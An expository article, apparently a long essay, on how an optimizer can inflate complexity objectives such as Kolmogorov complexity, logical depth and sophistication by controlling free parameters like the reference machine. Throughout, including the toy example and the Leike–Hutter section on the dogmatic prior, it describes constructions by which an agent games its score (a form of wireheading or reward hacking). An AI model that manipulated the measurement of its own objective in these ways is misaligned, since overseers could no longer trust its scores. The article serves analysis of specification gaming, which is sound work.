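# Exploiting free parameters when optimizing a complexity objective

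## What is a complexity objective, and which parameters does it leave open?

A complexity objective is a score for how complex, organized or orderly something is, used as a goal. An optimizer, which could be a person acting on an ethical principle or a machine-learning system acting on a reward, picks the action that makes the score largest. Most of these scores come from computer science and physics, where researchers devised them to describe objects. Calculating any of them requires choices that the object does not determine, such as which computer to measure programs on, which physical states count as the same, or which stretch of data to look at. These choices are called free parameters.

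An optimizer with some influence over the free parameters may be able to raise its score without making anything more complex, by changing the parameters so that the existing world scores higher. How much it can raise the score this way depends on the measure, and on who controls the parameters and when.

### Proposals to maximize complexity

In their 2019 book chapter *Universal Ethics*, Vidal and Delahaye look for a foundation of ethics that any agent capable of valuing things could adopt, whether human, robot, software or extraterrestrial. They argue that ethical systems centred on human happiness can't be used to determine whether it would be bad to destroy a newly found planet full of life, or to explain why a symphony has value in itself. They start from what people already want to preserve: living beings, books, works of art and scientific theories. These things all took a long time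 to make and have many finely adjusted parts. They conclude that organized complexity is the intrinsic value these things share.

They measure complexity by logical depth, which the IBM physicist Charles Bennett introduced in the 1980s. An object's logical depth is roughly the number of computing steps it takes to produce the object from its shortest description. They reject energy as a measure. One existing proposal equates complexity with the rate at which energy flows through a system per unit of mass, which gives a painting zero complexity. Another counts the solar energy that went into making a thing, which would give an aluminium ingot a high score.

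Three imperatives follow. The first is to preserve existing organized complexity, including endangered species and the last copy of a book (destroying one of a hundred copies is less grave). The second is to augment it. The third is to "recursively promote" it, which means supporting whatever preserves and augments it, directly or through any number of intermediate steps. Vidal and Delahaye give the example of a mathematician: finding a theorem is level 0, writing a book about it is level 1, funding a library that keeps the book is level 2, and helping a government collect taxes for libraries is level 3.

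Much of their case rests on how well these imperatives recover values that people already hold, but the imperatives match those values less closely than it seems. They concede that applying the imperatives strictly would at first sight rank a genius above an average person, and they avoid this conclusion by appealing to democracy and social efficiency rather than to depth. Still, they suggest that the growth of organized complexity could serve as the utility function in a utilitarian framework. Their ethics would then be a complexity objective in the strict sense, whatever rule one uses to add up complexity across the parts of the world.

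In a talk, *Computation and Civilization*, Bennett (2013) asked whether the theory of computation could supply a criterion, not centred on humans, for what civilization ought to foster and preserve. A forum post, *Use logical depth relative to human history as objective function for superintelligence*, applies the idea to an imagined machine that is all-powerful at optimizing some function of what it perceives. Such a machine would end human history if it maximized paperclips, so the post proposes an objective meant to keep that history going. Some AI researchers have also proposed rewarding an agent for compression progress, the improvement over time in how well its model compresses its data.

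Another forum post, *Complexity based moral values*, suggests more tentatively that common moral judgments track some intuitive notion of complexity. For example, happiness seems good to people when it comes through rich stimuli and intricate neural circuitry, but not when it comes from a wire and a battery. One commenter replied that humans do value complex things, but that the complexity results from what they value and is not something to strive for in itself. Another exchange noted that pursuing complexity at face value would mean pursuing entropy, so heating a person to the highest attainable temperature would maximize the score. Someone added that the class of states to which one compares the resulting hot soup is arbitrary, and that one could contrive a class in which different "flavors" of soup count as complex. The comparison class is thus a free parameter, and the formal measures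 have free parameters of their own.

### Four measures

Three bit strings show how the measures differ: a million zeros, the results of a million coin tosses, and the first million binary digits of π.

Real objects are not strings, so someone must first encode them as strings. Vidal and Delahaye treat translation into zeros and ones as losing no generality. Bédard (2020) is more careful, saying in *Relativity of Depth and Sophistication* that whether one can robustly represent the objects around us in digital form is not a simple question, and assigning it to the philosophy of science. Bennett points out in *Complexity in the Universe* that when a physical state varies continuously, the encoding needs a coarse-graining, a rule that groups detailed states into classes treated as the same. One must also decide how much of the world to encode. For example, Vidal and Delahaye ask whether the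 history of a human being begins at birth, at the parents' birth, at the origin of life, or at the origin of the universe.

**Kolmogorov complexity.** The Kolmogorov complexity of a string x is the length in bits of the shortest program that outputs x on a reference machine U:

K_U(x) = min { length(q) : U(q) = x }

Here q ranges over programs, and U is a universal computer, one that can imitate any other computer. The million zeros have a very low value, since a one-line loop prints them, and the digits of π have a low value because a short program computes them. The coin tosses almost certainly have a value close to a million, because there are so few short programs that fewer than one string in a thousand has a program more than ten bits shorter than the string. Random strings therefore have the highest values, which is why Vidal and Delahaye do not use this measure as their value.

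The formula contains U, and a different machine can give a different number. Bédard (2025), in *Lecture Notes on Algorithmic Information Theory*, states and proves the result that connects one machine to another, the invariance theorem. For any two universal machines U and V there is a constant b, which depends on U and V but not on the string, such that

|K_U(x) − K_V(x)| ≤ b for every string x.

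To prove this, we put a fixed set of instructions that makes U imitate V in front of any program for V. The combined program runs on U, so a string's shortest program on U is at most as long as its shortest program on V plus the instructions. The same argument works in the other direction. In Bédard's example, the shortest Lisp and Python programs for a string differ in length by at most a constant that is the same for all strings. The theorem requires a slightly strict sense of "universal", in which one machine can run another's programs once a fixed prefix is added. Bédard describes a machine that can imitate every other but fails this condition because it accepts programs only in a notation that makes them vastly longer.

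**Logical depth.** Bennett wanted a quantity that increases when a system organizes itself, but thermodynamic quantities do not behave this way. In *What increases when a self-organizing system organizes itself?* (2012), he describes a flask of sterile nutrient. Adding a single bacterium hardly changes the free energy in the flask but greatly increases the organized complexity. When the bacterium multiplies, the free energy falls a great deal and the organized complexity changes little. According to Bennett, organized objects all contain evidence of a long causal history. If the shortest program for an object is its most plausible explanation, the program's running time is the number of steps in the object's most plausible history.

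Antunes, Bauwens and colleagues (2013), in *Sophistication vs Logical Depth*, use a simple form of the definition, which in the present notation is

depth_s(x) = min { time(q) : U(q) = x and length(q) ≤ K_U(x) + s }

The logical depth of x is the shortest running time among programs that output x and are within s bits of the shortest such program, where s is the significance level. Without s, a program one bit longer than the shortest would be ignored even though it might run far faster. *Randomness, Information, and Complexity* (2012) warns that when s is small, a small change in the sequence or the computer could change the depth drastically. Vidal and Delahaye define depth as the running time of the shortest program, which amounts to setting s to zero. This removes a free parameter but makes their version the least stable.

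The zeros are shallow because a short loop produces them quickly. The coin tosses are also shallow, because the shortest program for them does little more than contain the string and print it. Vidal and Delahaye give the first million digits of π as an example of a string with large depth. Bennett is more cautious about the second million digits. They look random, and a short, slow program produces them, but no known program for them is both short and fast. They may therefore well be deep, though nobody has proved it.

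**Sophistication.** A shortest description often mixes pattern with accident. Think of a grainy photograph, where part of the description concerns the scene and the rest specifies the grain. Sophistication is the size of the part that describes the structure. To make this exact, Bédard lets a model of x be a finite set S of strings that contains x. One can then describe x in two steps: describe S, then give the position of x within S, which takes about log₂|S| bits. The sophistication of x is the complexity of the simplest model for which this two-step description is nearly as short as the best possible:

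soph_c(x) = min { K(S) : x is in S and K(S) + log₂|S| ≤ K(x) + c }

(The exact version adds a small constant for the instructions that join the two steps.) For the coin tosses, the set of all million-bit strings is a good enough model, and it takes very few bits to describe. *Kolmogorov Last Discovery?* (2023) quotes Koppel, who gave an early account of the measure in 1988, as saying that a random string has high complexity but an empty structural description. For the zeros and for π, the set containing only the string itself is a good enough model, and it is also simple because both strings have short programs. So none of the three strings is sophisticated. Some unusual strings do have nearly the highest possible sophistication. Antunes and colleagues note that these strings encode which shorter programs ever halt, which no program can determine in general.

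The definition leaves open the reference machine, the kind of model and the resolution c, which sets how close a description must be to the shortest one. Bédard reports that replacing finite sets with probability distributions, or changing the principle for selecting a model, gives essentially the same measure. The choice of c matters more, and Antunes and colleagues conclude that a string's sophistication is a function of c rather than a single number.

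**Negentropy** is the difference between the highest entropy a system could have and its actual entropy. *An Information-Theoretic Formalism for Multiscale Structure in Complex Systems* (2014) traces the measure to the physicist Erwin Schrödinger, who wanted to express the order in living things. It rewards order, so crystals and blank pages score highly.

Entropy depends on how states are grouped. *Foundations of entropy in complex systems* (2026) uses five dice as an example. A microstate is a full record of which die shows which face, so there are 6⁵ = 7,776 microstates. Someone who records only the average sees 26 macrostates, one for each sum from 5 to 30. Exactly one microstate has the sum 30, while 780 have the sum 17, the most for any sum. If the entropy of a throw is the logarithm (to base 2) of the number of microstates in its class, then five sixes have zero entropy and a throw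 that adds up to 17 has the maximum, about 9.6 bits. Negentropy, the maximum entropy minus the throw's entropy, is then about 9.6 bits for five sixes and zero for the other throw. But we could just as well group throws by, say, the number of different faces showing, which would give different classes and scores.

Some physicists build this dependence into the definition. *Basics of observational entropy* (2020) defines the entropy of a quantum state relative to a coarse-graining, and shows that a finer coarse-graining never raises it. According to *Unification of observational entropy with maximum entropy principles* (2025), which states count as having low entropy depends partly on the observer, although coarse-grainings that nobody has specially chosen tend to assign high entropy to the same states. One can also compute the entropy of an ensemble, a probability distribution of which the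 actual state is supposedly a typical member. One then has to choose an ensemble instead of a coarse-graining.

The maximum entropy must also be defined. Schrödinger's version compares the system with others of the same matter, energy and volume. *Cosmology, initial conditions, and the measurement problem* (2010) fixes quantities such as mean energy and mean chemical concentrations. It also notes that the maximum can grow in an evolving universe, so entropy and order can increase together.

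The table gives rough scores for the three strings. For negentropy it groups the strings by how many ones they contain.

| Measure | A million zeros | A million coin tosses | A million binary digits of π | Settings to supply |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Kolmogorov complexity | very low | about a million bits | very low | encoding, reference machine |
| Logical depth | low | low | perhaps high, unproven | encoding, reference machine and its unit of time, significance level |
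| Sophistication | low | low | low | encoding, reference machine, class of models, resolution |
| Negentropy | near the maximum | near zero | near zero | coarse-graining or ensemble, constraints that fix the maximum |

"Maximize complexity" could mean producing noise, blank paper, or something like the digits of π, even before anyone adjusts a free parameter.

A complexity objective can leave two more parameters open. The first is any data the program may receive as input, since the score then measures complexity relative to those data. For example, measuring depth relative to human history, as one proposal suggests, requires choosing a string to represent that history. The second, in practice, is the approximation algorithm, because no algorithm computes Kolmogorov complexity or logical depth for every string. Vidal and Delahaye accept this and expect to use approximations, as people already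 do for Kolmogorov complexity.

### Three readings of "maximize complexity"

The score is C(w; p), where w is a state of the world and p is the full set of settings. The instruction to maximize C is incomplete until it specifies how to treat p, and at least three choices are possible.

- On the *fixed* reading, somebody sets p to a value p₀ in advance and the optimizer chooses only w. It maximizes C(w; p₀).
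- On the *chosen* reading, the optimizer picks both. It maximizes C(w; p) over all pairs of w and p.
- On the *found* reading, p is whatever the world supplies when the scoring takes place. Since p now depends on w, the optimizer maximizes C(w; p(w)).

The found reading is easy to adopt by accident. For example, a rule might count program lengths on "the most widely used computer" without specifying a date. At any moment that description fits a definite machine, but an optimizer with enough influence can change which machine it is.

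A toy example with invented scores shows how the three differ. Let p₁ be the computer in general use today and p₂ a rival design. In state A, p₁ stays in general use. In state B, the optimizer has spent some of its effort on replacing p₁ with p₂ and has achieved less otherwise.

| | p₁ | p₂ |
| --- | --- | --- |
| State A | 4 | 9 |
| State B | 2 | 6 |

If p is fixed at p₁, the optimizer brings about A and scores 4. It would also bring about A if p were fixed at p₂. If it may choose p, it brings about A and declares p₂ to be the reference machine, for a score of 9. On the found reading, A comes with p₁ and B comes with p₂, so the optimizer can score 4 with A or 6 with B, and it brings about B. It does this even though B scores lower than A on both machines, because B comes with the machine that gives higher scores.

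The proposals do not always specify which reading applies. Vidal and Delahaye define the shortest program without naming a machine, so their wording fits all three readings. In the forum proposal for a superintelligence, the reading depends on whether "human history" means a record frozen before the system starts (the fixed reading) or whatever record exists when the system computes its score.

Two older ideas, wireheading and Goodhart's law, describe this kind of problem. Wireheading is raising a score by acting on the process that produces or records it rather than on what it was meant to measure. Goodhart's law is the observation that a measure tends to stop tracking what it was chosen to track once somebody optimizes it hard. Declaring p₂ in the toy case looks like wireheading, since A's score rises from 4 to 9 while A itself is unchanged. The move to B fits both descriptions, because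 the optimizer swaps the measuring machine and its score rises from 4 to 6 even though B is less complex than A on either machine.

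## How much can the choice of reference machine change a score based on program length?

If the optimizer may design the reference machine, it can change the score without limit. Kolmogorov complexity is the clearest example because its formula includes the reference machine and the invariance theorem seems at first to make the choice of machine unimportant.

### Three machines

Each machine below is a modified version of an ordinary universal machine U, and must itself be universal in the strict sense that the invariance theorem requires. In Müller's *Stationary Algorithmic Probability*, one machine emulates another if it runs the other's programs when they are placed after a fixed prefix. These prefixes can be chained. If one prefix makes the new machine behave like U, and another makes U behave like some machine T, then the two in a row make the new machine behave like T. So to show that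 a new machine is universal, we only need one prefix that makes it behave exactly like U.

The first machine, P, runs only programs that begin with n ones:

P(1ⁿq) = U(q), and P never halts on any other input.

Here 1ⁿ means n ones in a row, and q is any program for U. The prefix 1ⁿ makes P behave like U, so P is universal. Every program for P is n bits longer than the program for U inside it, so K_P(x) = K_U(x) + n for every string x. An optimizer that chooses the machine can always raise its score by choosing a larger n, so the score has no maximum. It can do this without improving the world. For example, a blank page measured on P with n equal to a billion scores higher than any million-bit string measured on U.

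The second machine, M, is Müller's. He takes a string s of a million coin tosses and gives it a program one bit long:

M(0) = s, M(1q) = U(q), and M never halts on any other input.

The prefix 1 makes M behave like U. The complexity of s is almost certainly about a million bits on U, but it is 1 bit on M. Every other string has a complexity one bit higher on M than on U. Müller calls M "bad" and says it seems quite unnatural, but he points out that there is no obvious way within the theory to prefer U to M. *Towards a stable definition of Kolmogorov-Chaitin complexity* (2008) describes a similar trick, a tailor-made programming language in which a very short program stands in for a long one.

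An optimizer that wants a high score can benefit from a machine that lowers complexity if the score is growth, meaning the complexity of the final state minus that of the starting state. Suppose the starting state is s and the optimizer flips one bit of it. On U this changes the complexity very little, because specifying the position of the flipped bit, which takes about 20 bits, is enough to turn either string into the other. On M the starting state has complexity 1 and the altered string still has complexity of about a million, so the flip raises the score by about a million bits.

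The third machine, W, puts a surcharge on one string s, which can now be any string:

W(0q) = U(q), unless U(q) = s, in which case W never halts.

W(1ⁿ⁺¹q) = U(q) for every q, and W never halts on any other input.

After a 0, W runs q as U would, but loops forever instead of printing if the output is s. Programs that start with 0 therefore never print s, so they alone don't make W universal. W is universal because it behaves exactly like U after a prefix of n + 1 ones. The shortest program for s on W is this prefix followed by the shortest program for s on U, so the complexity of s rises by n + 1 bits. Every other string can use the 0, so its complexity rises by 1 bit.

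| Machine | Prefix that makes it behave like U | Effect on s | Effect on every other string |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| P (padding) | n ones | n bits more | n bits more |
| M (Müller's) | a single 1 | about a million bits falls to 1 | 1 bit more |
| W (surcharge) | n + 1 ones | n + 1 bits more | 1 bit more |

P doesn't change how strings rank by complexity, but W can move any string to the top. For example, let U be the universal machine in Tromp's *Binary Lambda Calculus*, which describes a minimal programming language he invented in 2004 to give Kolmogorov complexity a simple, concrete definition. On that machine, no string's complexity exceeds its length by more than 4 bits. Let s be a million zeros and let n be two million. Although s is highly regular, it is the most complex million-bit string on W, with a complexity above two million, while every other string of that length has a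 complexity of at most 1,000,005.

W could check the output for any property that a program can always decide in finite time, instead of comparing it with s. The surcharge could then apply to a whole class of outcomes that the optimizer favors.

### Why the invariance theorem permits this

The invariance theorem holds for all three machines. The constant that connects U to P is n, the one for W is n + 1, and the one for M is about a million. The theorem gives a constant once a pair of machines is chosen, but it doesn't give a single constant that works for every pair.

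If two machines are fixed in advance, some constant bounds the difference between their scores on every string. But if an optimizer chooses the second machine afterwards, it can make n larger than any constant set beforehand.

Bédard calls the choice of machine irrelevant for large enough strings, which is true when the two machines stay fixed as the strings grow. But an optimizer deals with a world whose description has some finite length, and it can choose n after seeing that length. *A Decomposition Method for Global Evaluation of Shannon Entropy* (2016) makes a related point about practical measurement: the constant can be arbitrarily large, and the theorem gives no rate at which the values from different machines converge.

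A rule that limits the damage must require both that U can emulate the new machine with a short prefix and that the new machine can emulate U with a short prefix. The first requirement excludes M, because the prefix would have to contain the million random bits of s, but it still allows P. To emulate P, U needs little more than a description of n, and even an enormous number such as 10¹⁰⁰ has a very short description. The first requirement also allows the surcharge machine if s is simple, such as a million zeros. The second requirement excludes P and W when n is large. Someone still has to choose U and the limits on the two prefix lengths.

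### What a machine fixed in advance guarantees

Suppose that somebody names U and V before the optimizer starts, and let c be the constant that connects them. Consider the finite set of strings that the optimizer could bring about. Let x be the string in the set with the highest complexity on U, and y the one with the highest complexity on V. Then

K_V(x) ≥ K_U(x) − c ≥ K_U(y) − c ≥ K_V(y) − 2c.

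The first and last steps use the invariance theorem, once for x and once for y. The middle step holds because nothing in the set scores higher on U than x does. So an optimizer that maximizes complexity on U also comes within 2c bits of the maximum on V, however large the set is.

We can tighten this bound by using a separate constant for each direction. If K_V(z) ≤ K_U(z) + a and K_U(z) ≤ K_V(z) + b for every string z, the same steps show that x falls short by at most a + b bits. If V is the padding machine, a is n and b is −n, so the shortfall is zero, as expected when the order of the strings doesn't change. If V is the surcharge machine, a is n + 1 and b is −1, so the shortfall is at most n, the size of the surcharge relative to other strings.

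The highest possible score hardly depends on which ordinary machine the designer picks, but the record that achieves it is random noise. Suppose the optimizer controls a record L bits long. There are 2ᴸ such records and only 2ᴸ − 1 programs shorter than L bits, so on any machine at least one record has a complexity of L or more. A program can also print any record by quoting it, which takes L bits plus a constant (4 bits on Tromp's machine), so the maximum is close to L. A record filled by tossing coins almost certainly comes close to this maximum, so the optimizer wouldn't have to search for one.

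Naming the machine early enough stops the optimizer from inflating the score through the machine. It does nothing about what the score rewards. (Logical depth and sophistication do not reward noise, but they depend on the machine in their own ways.)

### The small-constant reply

Many people who use Kolmogorov complexity would regard the three machines as curiosities, since nobody programs on them. *Is Randomness "native" to Computer Science?* (Ferbus-Zanda and Grigorieff, 2004) quotes a similar answer that Kolmogorov gave in 1965. He expected "reasonable" machines to give estimates that differed by hundreds of bits, not tens of thousands, so that one could speak of the complexity of *War and Peace* as if it were a single number. He also doubted that anyone could remove the remaining uncertainty by picking a particular machine "without explicit arbitrariness".

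The figures for small languages support his claim. Tromp's universal machine takes 232 bits in its own language. He also wrote an interpreter for Brainfuck, a language with eight commands, that takes 829 bits in a byte-based version of his language. So switching from Brainfuck to Tromp's language can raise a string's complexity by little more than 829 bits. He leaves the interpreter for the other direction as an exercise, so this figure limits the change in only one direction. In *The Limits of Mathematics*, Chaitin, one of the founders of the theory, finds comparable overheads on a Lisp-based machine. A program there that spells out a string by writing each bit twice needs 140 extra bits. *War and Peace* takes millions of bits even after compression, so a constant of this size changes its complexity by less than a tenth of one percent.

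Richer languages can have larger constants. *LambdaLisp*, a Lisp interpreter written in the notation Tromp uses, fills 42 pages. It includes features such as classes and garbage collection, and a plainer Lisp could surely have a shorter interpreter, but "hundreds of bits" looks optimistic for languages people use every day.

The reply holds when the machines come from a finite list that the optimizer can't change. Such a list has finitely many pairs of machines, so a single constant covers all of them. An optimizer that chooses its machine last therefore gains at most that constant over one that must use a particular machine from the list. The reply fails if the optimizer may add a language or edit an existing one. Programming languages come with standard libraries, which can contain data. Adding the string s to a library gives s a very short program and makes the language an everyday version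 of Müller's machine.

The constant must also be small compared with the differences in complexity that decide between options. Suppose two possible worlds each take a trillion bits to describe but differ in complexity by 300 bits. A constant of 829 bits is negligible compared with either total but could still reverse their order. For short strings, the constant can dominate the whole measurement. *LT^2C^2* (2013), a study of short sequences, treats this as a fundamental problem.

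Finally, the score has to count bits directly. Some scores put program length in an exponent, where a difference of ten bits can be decisive.

### Leike and Hutter on scoring agents

The best-studied example is a measure of intelligence that Legg and Hutter proposed in 2007. It is not a complexity objective, since it rewards an agent for succeeding at tasks, but it has the same free parameter. An agent follows a policy π, a rule that selects an action given everything the agent has seen so far. In each environment ν it receives rewards, and V_ν(π) is the total reward it can expect, with later rewards counting for less and the whole scaled to lie between 0 and 1. The score adds this up over all computable environments:

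Υ_U(π) = Σ_ν 2^(−K_U(ν)) × V_ν(π)

Here K_U(ν) is the length of the shortest program for environment ν on reference machine U. Each extra bit halves an environment's weight, so simple environments count for more, and the reference machine determines which environments are simple. If changing the machine shortens one environment's program by ten bits relative to the others, that environment's relative weight increases by a factor of 1,024.

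AIXI is a theoretical agent that Hutter introduced in 2000. It considers every computable environment that could have produced its observations so far, weights each one by its simplicity, and takes the action with the highest expected future reward. No computer can run it exactly. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026) describes it as the best-understood formal limit of machine intelligence. AIXI gets the highest possible score when it uses the same reference machine as the score. Legg and Veness (2011), in *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure*, expected it to score highly on any reference machine if it could train on samples before the test.

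Leike and Hutter (2015), in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, do not allow for such training, and they reach the opposite conclusion. They first show how to rig the score against AIXI. They build an environment that gives a reward of 0 forever if the agent's first action is the one AIXI would take, and 1 forever otherwise. They then choose a machine on which this environment has such a short program that it carries almost all the weight. On that machine, AIXI scores nearly 0 and some other policies score nearly 1.

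They also show that any policy a computer can carry out, including "do nothing", scores as close to the maximum as one likes on some machine. The proof rests on what they call the dogmatic prior. A prior is the set of weights that an agent gives to environments before it has seen anything, and changing the machine changes the prior. The construction goes as follows:

1. Pick any computable policy π and a small number ε.
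2. Define an environment that behaves just like AIXI's usual weighted mixture of environments for as long as the agent follows π. From the first departure onwards, it pays 0 forever. Leike and Hutter call this outcome "hell".
3. Give the new environment a weight of 1/2 and the usual mixture a weight of ε/2.

If ε = 0.01, AIXI is about 99% sure that disobeying π leads to hell. Disobeying can earn a reward of at most 1 in the remaining cases, which is worth about 0.0099 in expectation. Obeying is worth as much as it would be under the usual mixture, so AIXI obeys as long as that value exceeds 0.01. Experience never corrects the mistake, because the new environment and the usual mixture predict the same observations unless AIXI disobeys.

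So AIXI with this prior acts like π until the remaining rewards hardly count. Since AIXI has the top score on its own machine, π's score there is close to the top. A do-nothing agent that could choose the reference machine could therefore get a nearly perfect intelligence score without changing its behavior.

The dogmatic prior can also make the agent perform worse while the reference machine used for scoring stays the same. In a task that gives a reward of 1 for each correctly predicted bit, the prior can keep AIXI on a policy that gets only every third bit right, which is worse than guessing.

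Short prefixes do not protect against this. Leike and Hutter calculate how many bits the two machines need to emulate each other. When ε is 0.001, the dogmatic machine needs only about ten bits to emulate the ordinary one. The ordinary machine needs roughly a description of itself, π and ε to emulate the dogmatic one, which is short if π is as simple as doing nothing. A rule that required short prefixes in both directions could therefore allow the dogmatic machine, even though the same rule limits how much the choice of machine can change Kolmogorov complexity. Leike and Hutter add that such a rule only shifts the choice to the machine used to measure the prefixes.

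Another of their constructions resembles the padding machine. For an agent that cares only about its first m steps, they build a machine with no programs of m bits or fewer. The machine uses the first m bits of each program to scramble the agent's actions. Averaging over all the ways of scrambling cancels the effect of the actions, so every policy ties for the maximum score.

There are exceptions. An AIXI that cares only about the next reward still succeeds at predicting sequences, because threats to later rewards can't deter it. Extra exploration also helps. Leike and Hutter cite Lattimore's agent BayesExp, whose performance approaches the optimum on average over time whichever reference machine is used, although it must take exploratory actions that it knows are very likely to be extremely harmful. Exploration improves the agent's behavior but doesn't make the score any less dependent on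 the machine.

### Later work

Later authors have mostly accepted these results and asked what to do about them. Leike's thesis, *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016), adds a "Gödel prior" that stops a bounded version of AIXI from taking any action. *Computational Dualism and Objective Superintelligence* (2023) concludes that any claim about how well software performs is subjective if it leaves out the interpreter that runs the software. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) repeats the warning that a badly chosen prior can keep AIXI from ever learning to act optimally.

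*Reward-Punishment Symmetric Universal Intelligence* (2021) suggests, more optimistically, that dependence on the machine could be useful. To measure chess ability, for example, an examiner could choose a machine on which chess-related environments are the easiest to program. This makes sense when the examiner chooses the machine, but an agent with the same freedom would choose one that favors the tasks it is already good at.

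The same paper proposes using only symmetric machines, on which swapping rewards and punishments reverses the sign of an agent's score. This blocks the do-nothing result, because an agent that ignores rewards behaves the same way after the swap, so its score must equal its own negative and is therefore zero, the middle of the scale. A symmetric machine can still favor one agent over another among those that respond to rewards. *Universal Agent Mixtures and the Geometry of Intelligence* (2023) also suggests symmetry as a possible desirable property, but calls such properties elusive.

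Genewein and colleagues, including Legg and Hutter, write that people often consider the choice of machine irrelevant in the limit, but that it may matter in practice. As a possible remedy, they suggest collecting as much data as possible from interesting sources and training an approximate universal predictor or agent on it. Selecting the data would then be much the same choice as selecting a reference machine.

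## Are measures of structure, such as logical depth and sophistication, harder to inflate?

When a score counts program length, a record full of random noise comes close to the maximum on any ordinary machine. Noise scores low on logical depth and sophistication, which is the main reason their advocates prefer them. But a low score for noise on an ordinary machine doesn't guarantee that a measure is hard to inflate when an optimizer can change the settings. Depth is fairly hard to inflate on a fixed machine, because raising it takes computing time. Sophistication is easier to inflate, and on some machines noise gets the highest score.

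### The slow growth law

Bennett designed depth to obey a *slow growth law*, under which a fast deterministic process can't turn a shallow object into a deep one, and a fast random process can do so only with low probability. The law uses a slightly different definition of depth from the simple one given earlier. In *What increases when a self-organizing system organizes itself?*, an object is d-deep with s bits of significance if every program that produces it in fewer than d steps is compressible by at least s bits. Every quick explanation of such an object therefore contains ad hoc assumptions that make it at least s bits longer than necessary.

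To see why the law holds, suppose a fast process f turns x into y, and y is deep. If p is any quick program for x, then running p and then f produces y quickly. Because y is deep, this combined program must be compressible by at least s bits. If f has a short description, nearly all of that compression must come from p. Every quick program for x is therefore compressible by almost s bits, so x was already deep. If the process also uses coin tosses, the compression could come from the record of the tosses, but at most about two such records in a million are compressible by 20 bits or more.

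So an optimizer that faces a fixed machine can't get depth cheaply. A computer that performs 10¹⁸ steps per second for a year performs about 3 × 10²⁵ steps. Barring luck, it can't use shallow materials to make anything much deeper than that. Copying doesn't help, because Bennett notes that replicating a string, or padding it with zeros or random digits, hardly changes its depth. (A score that adds up the depths of separate objects loses this protection, since a million copies of a book would count a million times.)

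Running a system for as long as possible doesn't always increase its logical depth either. Bennett (2018), in *Occam's Razor, Boltzmann's Brain and Wigner's Friend*, considers a simple system that runs for a very long random time after reaching equilibrium. A program that reproduced the system's state by replaying its history would have to specify the exact number of steps, which takes about as many bits as printing the state directly. The state is therefore shallow despite its long history.

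The law does not prevent an optimizer from raising a score by moving existing depth into the region the score covers. Let x be a deep string and r a random string of the same length, and let y be the string that has a 1 wherever x and r differ. Separately, r and y are almost certainly shallow, but the pair is deep because x can be quickly recovered from it. If a score covers only one room, and the room contains r, then carrying y into the room makes the room's contents deep with almost no computation. The law still holds because the pair was already deep, but the score did not cover y until it was moved.

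### Machines that idle

Depth counts computing steps, so it depends on how fast the reference machine works. Suppose we modify U to wait a billion steps after every step it takes. Every depth becomes about a billion times larger, and the optimizer can make the waits arbitrarily long. The new machine still gives the same output for every program, so every string keeps exactly the same Kolmogorov complexity, and the constant in the invariance theorem is zero. A rule that limits prefix lengths therefore can't exclude this machine, though it can exclude the padding machine.

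Waiting after every step doesn't change which of two strings is deeper, but waiting only before printing a particular string can. Let J be a machine that runs every program as U does, except that it waits for N steps before it prints one chosen string. Program lengths again stay the same, but if the chosen string is a million zeros and N is large enough, this trivial string becomes the deepest object the optimizer could produce.

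Depth is machine-independent only among machines that can simulate each other efficiently, and even then only roughly. According to Bennett, depth and the slow growth law carry over from one such machine to another up to a polynomial in the running time. For example, one machine may need t² + 4t + 23 steps to do what another does in t. Asked whether depth is as independent of the computer as algorithmic complexity is, he answered "Less so." A quadratic difference in running time could turn a depth of 10¹² into 10²⁴, or reverse the order of two objects with depths of 10¹⁰ and 10¹².

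In the same discussion, the physicist Seth Lloyd asked whether a pull-tab from a beer can is as complex as the civilization that produced it. Bennett replied that the answer depends partly on the machine. A parallel machine can simulate all of a civilization's processes at once, so the civilization is deeper than the pull-tab only if it contains things that aren't plausible by-products of making beer cans. A serial machine has to simulate the processes one after another, which may increase the difference in depth.

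The result is tighter for Turing machines, a narrower family of simple theoretical computers that store their data on tapes. *On Logical Depth and the Running Time of Shortest Programs* (Antunes, Souto and Vitányi, 2013) cites a theorem that a machine with two work tapes can simulate n steps of one with more tapes in about n log n steps. For a computation of 10¹² steps, that is a slowdown by a factor of about 40, multiplied by a constant. The paper still fixes one reference machine, because running times can differ between machines.

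Building data into the machine causes a different problem. Another questioner asked Bennett about an operating system that prints the human genome when someone presses "H". He replied that a computer with the genome built in is not a simple computer, and that program lengths on it would differ from those on a simple one by at most a rather large constant.

The effect on depth is more drastic. Suppose the genome is deep on U, and let G be a machine that prints the genome in response to one short command but otherwise runs programs exactly as U does. The genome is shallow on G. Changing a single letter gives a string for which G has no such command, so the altered genome is about as deep on G as the original was on U. An optimizer rewarded for growth in depth could earn a very large reward for that one change. The slow growth law still holds, because it applies only up to an additive constant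 that depends on the machine, and for G that constant is about as large as the genome. According to Bennett, these constants are typically a few thousand bits for simple machines.

### One more bit of slack

The simple definition of depth also needs a significance level s, the number of bits by which a program may exceed the shortest one. Antunes, Souto and Vitányi prove that there is an infinite sequence of strings, each one bit longer than the last, in which every string has a significance level where adding a single bit lowers the string's depth. The size of this drop grows along the sequence faster than any computable function, so it eventually exceeds any exponential or tower of exponentials.

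Antunes, Souto and colleagues (2013), in *On the Logical Depth Function and the Running Time of Shortest Programs*, explain where the gap comes from. For some strings of n bits, even the fastest of the shortest programs runs for a time that outgrows every computable function of n, so the string's depth is enormous when s is zero. Once s reaches roughly n, the definition also allows a program that contains the whole string and prints it, which takes only about n log n steps. The depth therefore falls in about n one-bit stages, and at least one stage must account for 1/n of the fall or more, which is still an enormous amount.

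Since depth never rises as s increases, an optimizer that controls s would set it as low as possible. For strings like those in the theorem, there is no practical limit to how much depth this could add, but nobody can calculate their depths. The depth of more familiar strings may be much less sensitive to s. For example, the second million digits of π have a short, slow program. If every faster program is nearly as long as the digits themselves, the digits have the same depth at s = 10 as at s = 100,000.

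### Depth estimates depend on known algorithms

Logical depth depends on all the programs that could generate a string, but people can only estimate it from the programs they know. Someone who didn't recognize the digits of π would take them for noise and call them shallow. Finding a short but slow program that generates the digits would raise the estimate, and finding one that was both short and fast would lower it again.

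A string of answers to satisfiability problems is a standard example of a deep string. A satisfiability problem is the task of deciding whether a logical formula can be made true by setting each of its variables to true or false. Suppose a short program generates a fixed list of a million formulas, each with 1,000 variables, and records a 1 for each formula that can be satisfied and a 0 for each that can't. The obvious method tries up to 2¹⁰⁰⁰ settings for each formula, or about 10³⁰¹.

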